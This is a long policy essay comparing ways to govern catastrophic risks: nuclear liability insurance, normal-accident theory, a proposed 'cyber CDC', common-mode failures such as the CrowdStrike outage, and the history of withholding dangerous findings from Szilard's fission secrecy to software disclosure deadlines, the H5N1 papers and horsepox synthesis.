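Liability could make laboratories careful without requiring a regulator to approve each experiment. In 1957, however, the nuclear industry worried that liability would stop anyone from building reactors. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident, while an Atomic Energy Commission study that year estimated that an accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million in government coverage and capped liability at the combined $560 million.

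The industry has since taken over the government's share. Each American reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Victims of a serious release do not have to prove negligence. If damages exceed the limit, Congress has promised only to consider further action. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has passed ten trillion yen, several times the American limit. Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not insure against the worst accidents. But because all owners share the payment, each has a reason to care about safety at other plants, especially the worst-run ones.

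Esvelt's proposal for pandemics does the opposite, because its main purpose is to discourage dangerous research. Anyone whose actions led to a catastrophe with at least ten million deaths would be liable, even if someone else misused their results. Institutions would have to buy insurance, so professional risk analysts would price each danger in advance. No insurer could pay for a whole pandemic, so he would cap the coverage at a large fraction of the assets of reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

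If the cap were $50 billion and every laboratory pandemic reached the threshold, the expected claims for one laboratory would be $5 million to $50 million a year at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, and about $1.50 a year at Fouchier's. Premiums based on the higher estimates would end most of the research, while a premium based on Fouchier's would change nothing. Insurers would therefore have to settle the scientific dispute using the same limited records. That might still be an improvement, because an insurer that priced the risk too low would lose its own money, while a grant committee that underestimated it would not.

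The cap on insurance coverage weakens the incentive to avoid dangerous experiments more than Esvelt acknowledges. Even at only $1 million per life, ten million deaths would cost $10 trillion, of which the policy would cover $50 billion, or 0.5%. A premium based only on the covered losses could make a very dangerous experiment look affordable.

Proving liability is a bigger difficulty. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, whereas the source of a reactor meltdown is obvious. Insurers would charge less if they thought no court could trace a pandemic to a particular laboratory, and a laboratory that had an accident would have a strong reason to destroy the evidence. People would also dispute the death toll. The official count for COVID-19 is below Esvelt's threshold, while the WHO's estimate of excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone is around 15 million.

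### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Regulation and insurance both assume that a careful enough organisation can control the hazard. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted this in *Normal Accidents* (1984). At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, a light suggested that it had closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. Each fault was minor, but Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems where parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw (complex interactions) and steps follow one another too quickly for people to intervene (tight coupling). Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and restrict research on recombinant DNA, which he placed in the same dangerous group.

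Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. Aircraft carriers launch and land jets on a crowded deck at night with few serious accidents. Crews train constantly, and junior sailors can halt operations if they see danger. In one case, a seaman reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine might suck it in. Officers diverted the airborne aircraft, searched the deck, and later commended him. American nuclear plants also became more reliable after 1979, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor per year to less than one.

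In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder that was probably a bear, and a wrongly wired alarm in Wisconsin sent pilots running to nuclear-armed aircraft. A Hoover Institution study draws a similar lesson for biology from the four hydrogen bombs that the US military accidentally dropped on Spain in 1966. It argues that laboratories are unlikely to do better than a programme with such an extraordinary focus on safety. Safeguards built into the bombs prevented a nuclear explosion in Spain, but there is no equivalent safeguard for a virus that has left the laboratory.

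Perrow's theory fits laboratories less well than reactors. Most laboratory accidents are simple, such as a needle stick or a live sample mistaken for a dead one. There is also usually time to act, because an infected worker may not become contagious for a day or more. Training, honest reporting and prompt quarantine should therefore prevent much of the harm. The system becomes tightly coupled, leaving little time to intervene, only after the virus has spread outside the laboratory.

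Universities differ from aircraft carriers because students come and go and each institution writes its own training. Snyder and colleagues find that familiarity with safety varies widely. The organisations the Berkeley researchers studied also depended on people admitting mistakes. A five-year funding ban or unlimited liability for a pandemic would discourage that, so Snyder and colleagues would treat most violations as chances to learn and reserve penalties for recklessness and repeated offences.

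The number of laboratories matters under either theory. If every laboratory became ten times safer while their number grew tenfold, the total risk would stay the same. High-containment laboratories are becoming more numerous in countries with weak controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence for a new reactor regardless of who pays for it, but no agency has that power over most privately funded pathogen research in the United States.

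## Public health as a model for protecting computer networks, and the reverse

Private companies own most of the internet, and the United States still has no general rule in force requiring them to report attacks to the government. Since at least 2002, computer scientists have proposed filling this gap with a "cyber CDC", modelled on the US CDC, which gathers case reports from state health departments, runs reference laboratories and sends investigators to outbreaks. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, estimated that a well-designed worm could take over about ten million computers. Their proposed centre would detect outbreaks and help stop them, analyse malicious programs, and look for weak points that the next worm might use. At the time, people mostly identified new worms by emailing one another, which took hours.

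### Why markets may supply too little security

The argument for a cyber CDC has five steps:

1. Digital threats spread from one machine to another.
2. Anyone who secures a machine therefore protects other people too.
3. Owners pay the whole cost of security but get only part of the benefit, so they buy too little of it.
4. Public health agencies solved the same problem for infectious disease.
5. A similar agency would therefore make computers safer.

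Suppose a malicious program has a reproduction number of 0.9, so that each infection from outside leads to an average of ten infections, including itself. If every infection costs its victim $100, preventing the first one saves $1,000 in total but saves that machine's owner only $100. An owner who would have to spend $300 on prevention won't bother, even though the total savings would exceed the expense.

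Economists call something a public good if nobody can exclude people who don't pay for it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Mulligan and Schneider (2011), in *Doctrine for Cybersecurity*, judged that earlier approaches based on prevention, risk management and deterrence had all failed. They looked to public health because it treats protection as a public good. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, go further and call government coordination economically necessary. They propose a federal Cyber Public Health System that would set definitions, collect data, fund research and coordinate the response to major attacks.

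One company's security doesn't always protect others, though. A criminal who finds one company well defended may attack another instead, as a burglar moves on from a house with an alarm. The argument that security protects others works well for worms and shared information about threats, but less well for extortion aimed at the easiest targets.

The historical evidence for a national coordinating agency is also weak. Dykstra and Yurcik credit public health with about 25 of the more than 30 years that Americans have gained in life expectancy since 1900, which supports public spending on health. But life expectancy had already risen from about 47 to 67 by 1946, when the CDC opened. Much of that gain came from cities cleaning up their water and milk and from the work of local health boards. The closest digital counterpart of clean water is probably software with fewer flaws, which has to come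 from the manufacturers.

### Quarantine by internet provider

In October 2010 Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed applying quarantine, a much older public health measure, to infected home computers. Internet providers would cut the computers off from the network, clean and update them, and then reconnect them. In *The Plan to Quarantine Infected Computers*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2010) thought the idea worth considering and set out what any quarantine needs. Officials must be able to recognise the infection, the separation must be effective, the infected must be a minority, and the benefits must exceed the costs.

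University networks had met these conditions for years, because students found it easier to update their laptops than to evade the block. Schneier doubted that this would last if whole countries adopted quarantine. Malicious programs were not designed to evade quarantines because quarantines were so rare, and the people who wrote the programs would start working on ways out once it was worth the trouble. Someone would also have to decide which computers to cut off and hear appeals. A household might depend on its connection for telephone calls or a medical device. Music and film companies would also want the same power used against people who copied their work.

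A later Dutch trial shows that quarantine can work on a small scale. It covered 220 customers whose home devices were infected with Mirai, a malicious program that can be removed by restarting the device. Within two weeks, 92% of the infections in the quarantined group were gone. Well over half of the infections in the comparison groups also disappeared, so the gain from quarantine was smaller than the 92% figure suggests.

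### From the Morris worm to a private system

The United States had its chance to create a public agency after Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the early internet on November 2, 1988. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so that administrators could not block it by faking the presence of a copy. The copies accumulated and made machines extremely slow. Programmers worked out repairs within about a day, but many administrators had disconnected their machines for safety and could not receive the instructions.

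Smith (2016), in *Malware and Disease*, puts the number of computers affected at about a tenth of the 60,000 to 80,000 then online. Official reviews blamed poor communication for the slow response, and the Pentagon's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up a coordination centre, CERT/CC. One of its founders told Smith that the agency had stressed from the start that "we had no authority". The centre encouraged companies and other organisations to form their own response teams, and hundreds did.

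Smith used archives and more than a dozen interviews to compare cyber defence with disease surveillance, and found cyber defence more decentralised, private and voluntary. Doctors must report certain diseases to their state, and the states pass the information to the CDC voluntarily but, in practice, reliably. State epidemiologists have agreed on a national list of these diseases since 1951. Antivirus companies, by contrast, gave the same malicious program different names and counted it in different ways. The CDC started with hundreds of employees, while US-CERT, the government's cyber response team, started after 2001 with a few dozen.

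In 1989, congressional auditors called for a central body more like the CDC. The National Research Council did the same in 1991, as did CERT/CC itself in 1997. In 1998, President Clinton called on industry to create a single information-sharing centre, modelled partly on the CDC. Companies instead set up at least 19 centres, each for its own sector.

Smith attributes the difference mainly to politics. Americans built the CDC in the 1940s, when they were willing to create government agencies, and built their cyber defences in the 1980s and 1990s, when both parties wanted less government. Technology did not force the choice, because the internet had begun as a public project with military money. Britain opened a government-run National Cyber Security Centre in 2016, which supports this view. But it is hard to separate the effects of political opinion and private ownership using the history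 of one country, since private ownership had spread across the network by the mid-1990s. Smith also leaves open which system works better, although the constant criticism of cyber defence suggests to him that public health does.

Public health can also learn from this history. Smith warns that electronic records will not make hospitals share data, since even computing companies shared little about attacks. Researchers routinely identified machines infected with the Conficker worm, but nobody told the owners. Smith also suggests that the CDC sponsor an information-sharing centre with hospitals and technology companies, partly because people complain that information goes into the CDC and never comes back.

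His main warning, which now looks prescient, was that nobody should take the CDC for granted, because it would be very hard to create today. In *What Gives Me Hope About the Future of Public Health* (2026), the former CDC official Debra Houry describes the dismantling of federal health programmes and argues that states cannot replace national surveillance or reference laboratories. Trust for America's Health makes the same diagnosis in the title of *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). A cyber CDC would also depend on Congress and the president, so it could be weakened in the same way.

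### What would count as a cyber pandemic

Starting in 2008, the Conficker worm infected as many as ten million computers. Handler (2020), in *The 5×5*, cites such worms as evidence that several pandemics have already happened in cyberspace. Shostack and Dykstra (2024), in *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats*, think there have been none, mostly because they have a different view of what a pandemic does to people.

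Shostack and Dykstra define a pandemic-scale event as one that forces every member of a large group to live or do business differently for a month or more, or that violates a long-standing assumption. COVID-19 met both criteria. It violated planners' assumption that contagious people would have symptoms. The Slammer and Code Red worms met neither criterion for ordinary users. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 may have affected 674,000 organisations, the largest estimate Shostack and Dykstra could find, but most people only had to "follow these steps, once".

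An event that did qualify might require replacing hardware. In 2023 Barracuda told customers to replace some of its email security devices because of a flaw. If the large routers at the core of the internet had to be replaced for the same reason, manufacturers that normally deliver a handful a day would face orders for thousands.

The definition's one-month test is too strict, because it would exclude a week-long failure of hospital systems that killed thousands of people. The clause about assumptions is too broad. A broken encryption method would qualify, but Shostack and Dykstra say that such failures happen every few years, and they want to plan for events that happen every few decades. They also decline to estimate how likely a cyber pandemic is, so their case for preparing depends on how bad one could be.

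They draw six lessons from the American response to COVID-19. Three are that governments need reliable statistics before a crisis, clear roles, and plans that tell people what to do. The pandemic playbook lacked such instructions, and it is unclear whether the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would be in charge if every smartphone had the same flaw. The other three are that informal networks of experts often achieved more than official channels, poor communication reduced public trust in governments, and existing disadvantages made the damage worse. Communication would be harder in a cyber emergency because broadcasters and newspapers also depend on the internet. Administrators had a similar problem during the Morris worm of 1988, when they disconnected from the network they relied on to communicate.

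Shostack and Dykstra admit that the comparison has limits. Large software companies already know how to distribute software fixes, and an infected computer does not endanger the person repairing it. But Americans had about three months' warning of COVID-19, and a cyberattack might come with none.

### Cases without a population

Epidemiologists calculate a rate by dividing cases by the number of people at risk. Dykstra and Yurcik argue that cyber defence has no agreed definition of either number. The population at risk could be users, devices, accounts, networks or organisations, and the outcome could be a break-in, a day without service or a financial loss. Experts also often don't know how an infection got in, so they cannot choose between better passwords and faster repairs the way health officials choose between clean water and ventilation. As a result, nobody knows how many data breaches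 happened last year, or whether computers are safer than before.

The CrowdStrike outage shows how much the choice of population to measure matters. It crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but these included machines that airlines used to schedule crews and hospitals used to look up records. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. A count of devices would miss most of the harm. Dykstra and Yurcik suggest measuring whether people can still carry out everyday digital tasks, such as paying, navigating and reaching a doctor, much as nurses assess whether a patient can eat and dress without help.

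CyberGreen Institute's *Inaugural Workshop on Cyber Public Health* (2024) recommended measuring the health of whole populations of computers instead of concentrating on particular attackers and victims. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Lessons for Cybersecurity from the American Public Health System* presents a paper calling for national institutions to collect the data. Collecting such data is the most convincing part of the public health model because it doesn't require computers to resemble bodies. Road safety and aviation also depend on good statistics, though neither involves contagion.

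### Where computers differ from patients

The biggest advantage computers have over people is that their owners can wipe and restore them. When attackers erased 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, staff could reinstall the software. Dykstra and Yurcik see this as an opportunity, because researchers can try a defence on some machines, measure the result and start again, which no doctor could do with patients.

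Restoring a machine requires a clean copy, however, and does not help people hurt by the outage. Such outages can contribute to deaths, although Smith wrote in 2016 that malicious software was not lethal. In June 2024 criminals disabled Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and one of the hospitals later found that the delay had contributed to a patient's death.

Software companies can also send out a patch within hours, whereas a vaccine takes months to test. But the patch helps only if people install it, and they often don't, as happened with Slammer. Most of the delay in computing therefore comes after the patch exists, so it resembles slow vaccine uptake more than slow vaccine research.

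Distance gives computers little protection. As the security researcher Thomas Dullien told Handler, a machine in Wisconsin can infect one in Wuhan. So a country may get no warning from outbreaks abroad, and closing a border achieves little. Owners can create a kind of distance by dividing a network into sections with few connections between them, but each has to do this in advance.

EastWest Institute's *The Internet Health Model for Cybersecurity* points out that computers have no natural immune system and that human viruses do not attack on purpose. The second difference matters more for designing an institution. A pathogen can evolve around a vaccine, as Omicron partly did, but human attackers can also read a public report on how defenders detect them and change their methods. A cyber CDC would therefore have to withhold some of its findings, which would weaken the openness that makes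 disease surveillance useful to everybody.

Private ownership of computer networks makes it harder for an agency in Washington to run the response to an emergency, but does not prevent it from requiring reports or setting minimum standards. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Handler that governments lack the private sector's agility, expertise and direct control over the network. American nuclear reactors are privately owned too, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can inspect them and shut them down.

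### Contagion and common-mode failure

All these comparisons depend on something spreading. Some of the worst digital failures were instead common-mode failures, in which systems failed together because they shared a component, and a public health response would have done little against them.

The CrowdStrike outage is the clearest example of a failure that quarantine could not have contained, because no machine infected another. On July 19, 2024, the company sent a small data file to the security program that its customers ran on Windows. The program tried to read a 21st value where it had only 20, and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the crashed machines could not start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand over several days.

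Sending the file to a few customers first would have limited the damage. If it had gone to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million, and the company could have stopped the release there. CrowdStrike adopted such staged releases afterwards. But security updates often describe new attacks, so customers who get them later remain exposed while they wait.

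NotPetya, released in June 2017, spread first through a shared supplier and then from computer to computer. Attackers, whom Western governments identified as Russian military intelligence, tampered with an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. Once inside a network, the worm spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. It also stole passwords from infected machines, which let it reach patched ones. Handler cites a White House estimate of $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt 45,000 computers in ten days, but it recovered the records that controlled access to its network only because a power cut had taken one server in Ghana offline before the attack.

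| Event | What the victims shared | Spread between machines? | What could have limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Versions of Unix on two makes of computer | Yes | Earlier repairs, disconnection, more varied software |
| NotPetya, 2017 | An accounting program, then Windows | Yes, after the false update | Checks on updates, divided networks, offline backups |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One security program on Windows | No | Better testing, staged updates, a second supplier |

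Diversity helps in both cases, but in different ways. If a worm picks targets at random and can run on only half of them, its reproduction number halves. A drop from 1.8 to 0.9, for example, would make the outbreak die out. A very fast worm might still spread widely among the machines it can infect.

For common-mode failures, diversity does not reduce the average amount of trouble. Suppose ten hospitals each use software with a 1% chance of failing in any year, and each supplier serves the same number of hospitals and fails independently of the others:

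| Suppliers | Chance that at least one hospital loses its system | Chance that all ten do | Average number of hospitals affected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 9.6% | Practically zero | 0.1 |

With more suppliers, failures are more frequent, but an affected hospital can send its patients to a neighbour. Failures are rarer when all the hospitals share a single supplier, but they leave nowhere to send patients. Each hospital's chance of failure is 1% in every row, so buyers who look only at their own reliability have no reason to prefer a diversity of suppliers. This is the sort of market failure Dykstra and Yurcik describe, but the remedy is a rule about supplier concentration, which a disease agency would not normally write.

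### Shared suppliers in a pandemic

Public health has had common-mode failures too, including one at the CDC. In early February 2020 the CDC sent its new coronavirus test to state and local laboratories, and most found that it gave unreliable results. They had no approved alternative, so the United States did very little testing for about three weeks while the virus spread. South Korea began approving tests from private companies that same month. Designers of a cyber CDC should plan for this risk, because a central agency that supplies the only remedy is itself a shared component.

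Vaccines had the same weakness. COVAX, the international scheme to buy doses for poorer countries, relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India. When cases surged in India in March 2021, the government held back exports, and large deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. This was worse than an ordinary supplier failure because the pandemic that made the vaccines necessary also interrupted their supply. The probabilities in the hospital example assume independent failures, but failures during a pandemic are often linked.

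Having two products does not help if they depend on the same factory. A plant in Baltimore made ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and the AstraZeneca vaccines, and in early 2021 cross-contamination between them ruined about 15 million doses. The NotPetya malware also affected the vaccine supply by disrupting production at the drug company Merck, which then had to borrow doses of its HPV vaccine from a CDC stockpile.

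Planners should therefore find out which factories, ingredients, software and export licences their suppliers share, as well as how many suppliers they have. Shostack and Dykstra note that nobody outside a company like Cisco knows how many high-end routers it could make in a month, and health ministries often know as little about the capacity to make masks and vials. Spare capacity costs money every year and may sit idle for decades, so governments will probably have to pay for it. In March 2025 the European Commission proposed a Critical Medicines Act that would encourage public buyers to consider security of supply as well as price.

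Medicine is ahead of computing on staged release. A new vaccine goes to dozens of volunteers, then hundreds, then thousands, before anyone offers it to millions, partly because a faulty dose can't be removed once it has been injected. Computer companies may have been slower to adopt staged release because they can usually undo an update, but some updates are hard to undo, as CrowdStrike's customers found.

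### American and European rules in late 2026

Congress passed a law in 2022 to make the reporting of cyber incidents mandatory instead of voluntary. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours and about any ransom payment within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The requirement takes effect only when CISA issues its final rule, and the agency missed the legal deadline. CISA has sent the text to the White House budget office (law firm Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*). Key details were still uncertain in late September (Poireault, *US*, 2026), and the rule was still awaiting review on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

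CISA has meanwhile improved its voluntary incident form, which now asks about attackers' methods using terms from a widely used catalogue. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one purpose of the changes is to find connections between incidents. Epidemiologists do the same when they link cases to a common source, and shared terms for attack methods would fill part of the gap that Dykstra and Yurcik identified. But CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and it can analyse only what companies choose to send.

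Companies share more information about cyber threats when the law protects them from being sued for it. Infrastructure associations have asked Congress to renew for another ten years the 2015 law on sharing this information, and they cited attacks using AI as a reason to act quickly (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

American hospitals also rely on voluntary measures. ASPR, the federal office that prepares for pandemics, coordinates their cyber defence as well. Its *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026) recommends basic steps such as prompt patching and keeping an inventory of equipment, but does not require them. In October the White House began connecting South Carolina hospitals with free help from industry. DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*, traces this scheme to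 a similar one for Texas water companies.

The European Union relies more on compulsion. Its NIS2 directive requires essential businesses, including hospitals and power companies, to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive also covers serious failures not caused by an attacker, so an outage like CrowdStrike's can count. Member states were supposed to write it into national law by October 2024, but most were late. From September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already using.

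Since January 2025, European financial regulators have also been able to designate technology companies as critical if many banks and insurers depend on them. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not CrowdStrike. Supervisors can inspect these companies directly and penalise them for withholding information, but can only recommend changes to how they work.

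## Withholding dangerous findings in physics, software and virology

A cyber CDC would have to withhold some of what it learned, because attackers read public reports too. Scientists face the same problem when a discovery could help someone cause a catastrophe. Physicists tried voluntary secrecy in 1939, and the US government later imposed it by law. People who find flaws in software usually tell the maker first and everyone else later. Virologists normally publish, and Esvelt thinks they should act more like the software researchers.

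### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium could split. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists suspected him of wanting money from the patent and thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the version he then had in mind.

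News of fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, and Szilard wanted to keep Germany from learning whether it did. Fermi, then at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for one. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was likely to look for the neutrons too. The letter said only that a cable about secrecy might follow. None came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

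Columbia's physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into Prague, then asked the editor to hold them. Fermi disliked this but accepted the majority's wish. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists submit papers as usual, so that the submission date would show who had been first, but that journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr, though he doubted the plan would work.

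Joliot refused to join the pact because he believed in open science and feared that a rival would publish first, losing his team its chance of funding for nuclear power. He also doubted that two little-known refugees could maintain such a pact, or that anyone could keep the manuscripts from reaching Germany. The French also thought the finding was already public, because an American news agency had reported neutrons from uranium in February. That report actually concerned delayed neutrons, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by themselves. In April Joliot's team published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, and scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments.

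A second attempt worked. In 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold one predicting the element later named plutonium. That June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium without realising its importance. Protests at the publication helped Gregory Breit, a physicist with a seat on the National Research Council, to set up a review system. Editors sent potentially sensitive papers to Breit's committee, whose members read them by post and decided which to hold back. The official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful.

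Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked. France was falling to the German army, so nobody needed persuading about the danger. Breit could also write to editors as chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee. He did not need Joliot's consent, because French and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. As in the 1939 scheme, authors could expect their papers to be printed eventually, with the original date. Szilard had also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications.

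The most valuable secret may have been a measurement by Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and was therefore suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but gave way to a senior colleague. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to judge, because the German programme was short of much else. The mistake also shows a drawback of secrecy, since German physicists could have corrected their figure if anyone had published a better one.

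Congress replaced the voluntary system with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act restricted information about making nuclear weapons and their material, and allowed the death penalty for anyone who passed on such secrets with intent to injure the United States. Officials read the law as covering even ideas that private citizens worked out on their own. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. Such a leak is less dangerous in physics than in virology, because a reader who learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

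### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Software researchers rarely aim for permanent secrecy. In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes it once a repair is ready or a deadline has passed. CERT/CC, the coordination centre founded after the Morris worm, handles a typical case as follows:

1. A researcher reports the flaw to CERT/CC, usually after failing to get help from the maker.
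2. CERT/CC checks the report, contacts the maker and sets a publication date.
3. The maker writes and tests a patch. If possible, other companies whose products contain the same code get it early.
4. A week or two before the date, the maker and the researcher comment on a draft warning.
5. On the date, they all publish warnings that explain the flaw and how to get the patch.

CERT/CC usually publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if no patch exists. Without a deadline, a maker could put off an expensive repair while its customers remained at risk. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also justifies the deadline on the grounds that researchers who see no prospect of a repair often publish everything to force one. CERT/CC rejects a shorter deadline because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. It can publish earlier if attackers are already exploiting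 the flaw, or later if the flaw is in a technical standard.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, has long given makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In 2020 it waited the full 90 days even if the flaw was fixed sooner, hoping that makers would release patches early enough for customers to install them. According to Willis (2021), most makers did not speed up, so the team began waiting 30 days after a patch before releasing technical details. It did so reluctantly, because defenders use those details to judge how urgent a patch is, test whether it works, and look for similar flaws.

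AI changed these rules in 2026. On November 13, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would, with few exceptions, publish every flaw after a fixed 90 days, falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. With AI, the team now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and attackers have similar help. Three days later the AI company Anthropic, whose models also search for flaws, said it would cut its limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

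If attackers have a 5% chance a year of finding a particular flaw themselves, they have about a 1% chance of finding it during a 90-day wait. If AI raises their chance to 10% a month, they have a 27% chance of finding it in 90 days and a 10% chance in 30 days. The shorter limit helps only if the software maker repairs the flaw in time, because otherwise publication lets anyone exploit it. Software companies told Silvanovich that a sudden change might also make them neglect worse flaws reported by other people, or give up on deadlines altogether, so Project Zero is cutting the limit in stages.

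Google and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold details of a software flaw after a patch is released. Google's Project Zero has dropped its extra 30-day delay because attackers with AI can often work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Anthropic will still hold back full details for 30 days, down from 45, to give people time to install the update. That delay can protect users only from attackers who don't analyse patches, and there are probably fewer of them every month.

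Software flaws are now being found faster than they can be fixed. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12%. Some reports were very recent, but volunteers who maintain free software cannot handle thousands at once. The US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes as a way to check reports, remove duplicates and decide which repairs come first. In June, about 20 founding members, including large technology companies, launched a shared response team for critical open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

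### The H5N1 papers

In late 2011 Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. The virus seldom infects people, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with WHO-confirmed infections. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

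According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the journals agreed in principle, provided the government created a way to share the full papers with those who needed them. Nobody built one in time. In February 2012, a WHO meeting of mostly influenza specialists favoured full publication. On March 30, the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

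The board still saw a danger of misuse, but it had concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable an attack and that the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), the board also argued that countries cooperate against influenza only if information flows freely. Critics doubted that surveillance was good enough for officials to use the findings. Both papers appeared within three months.

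The US government had few other options. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains that federal policy keeps fundamental research open unless officials classify it, and nobody had classified these studies before they began. By the time the board met, the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his at a conference in Malta. The Dutch government, by contrast, had the legal power to make Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his final paper to *Science*. It used that power, then granted the licence.

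### Horsepox and the scientist who goes ahead

David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta synthesised horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of the smallpox virus, while working on a safer smallpox vaccine. *PLOS One* published their paper in January 2018, after other journals rejected it. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) argued that the work crossed a red line because it made smallpox easier to recreate. Inglesby's *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) made a similar case and called for stronger oversight.

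Evans replied that the paper described nothing that specialists did not already know, and the publisher judged that its benefits outweighed its risks. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, thought that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would rule out some attackers. But such work tends to get easier with time, so this argument is weaker now than it was in 2017.

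NTI's *Risky Business* points out that American rules on risky research did not apply to the horsepox work, because a private company had paid for it, it was done abroad, and the virus was not on the US list. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether this was a case of the "unilateralist's curse". If 100 scientists could each do something harmful, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and this can happen even if the other 99 judge correctly. Joliot was likewise able to defeat the 1939 agreement alone. One remedy is to defer to the majority, as Fermi did. Esvelt wants journals to adopt a version of this by refusing any paper that another journal has judged too dangerous.

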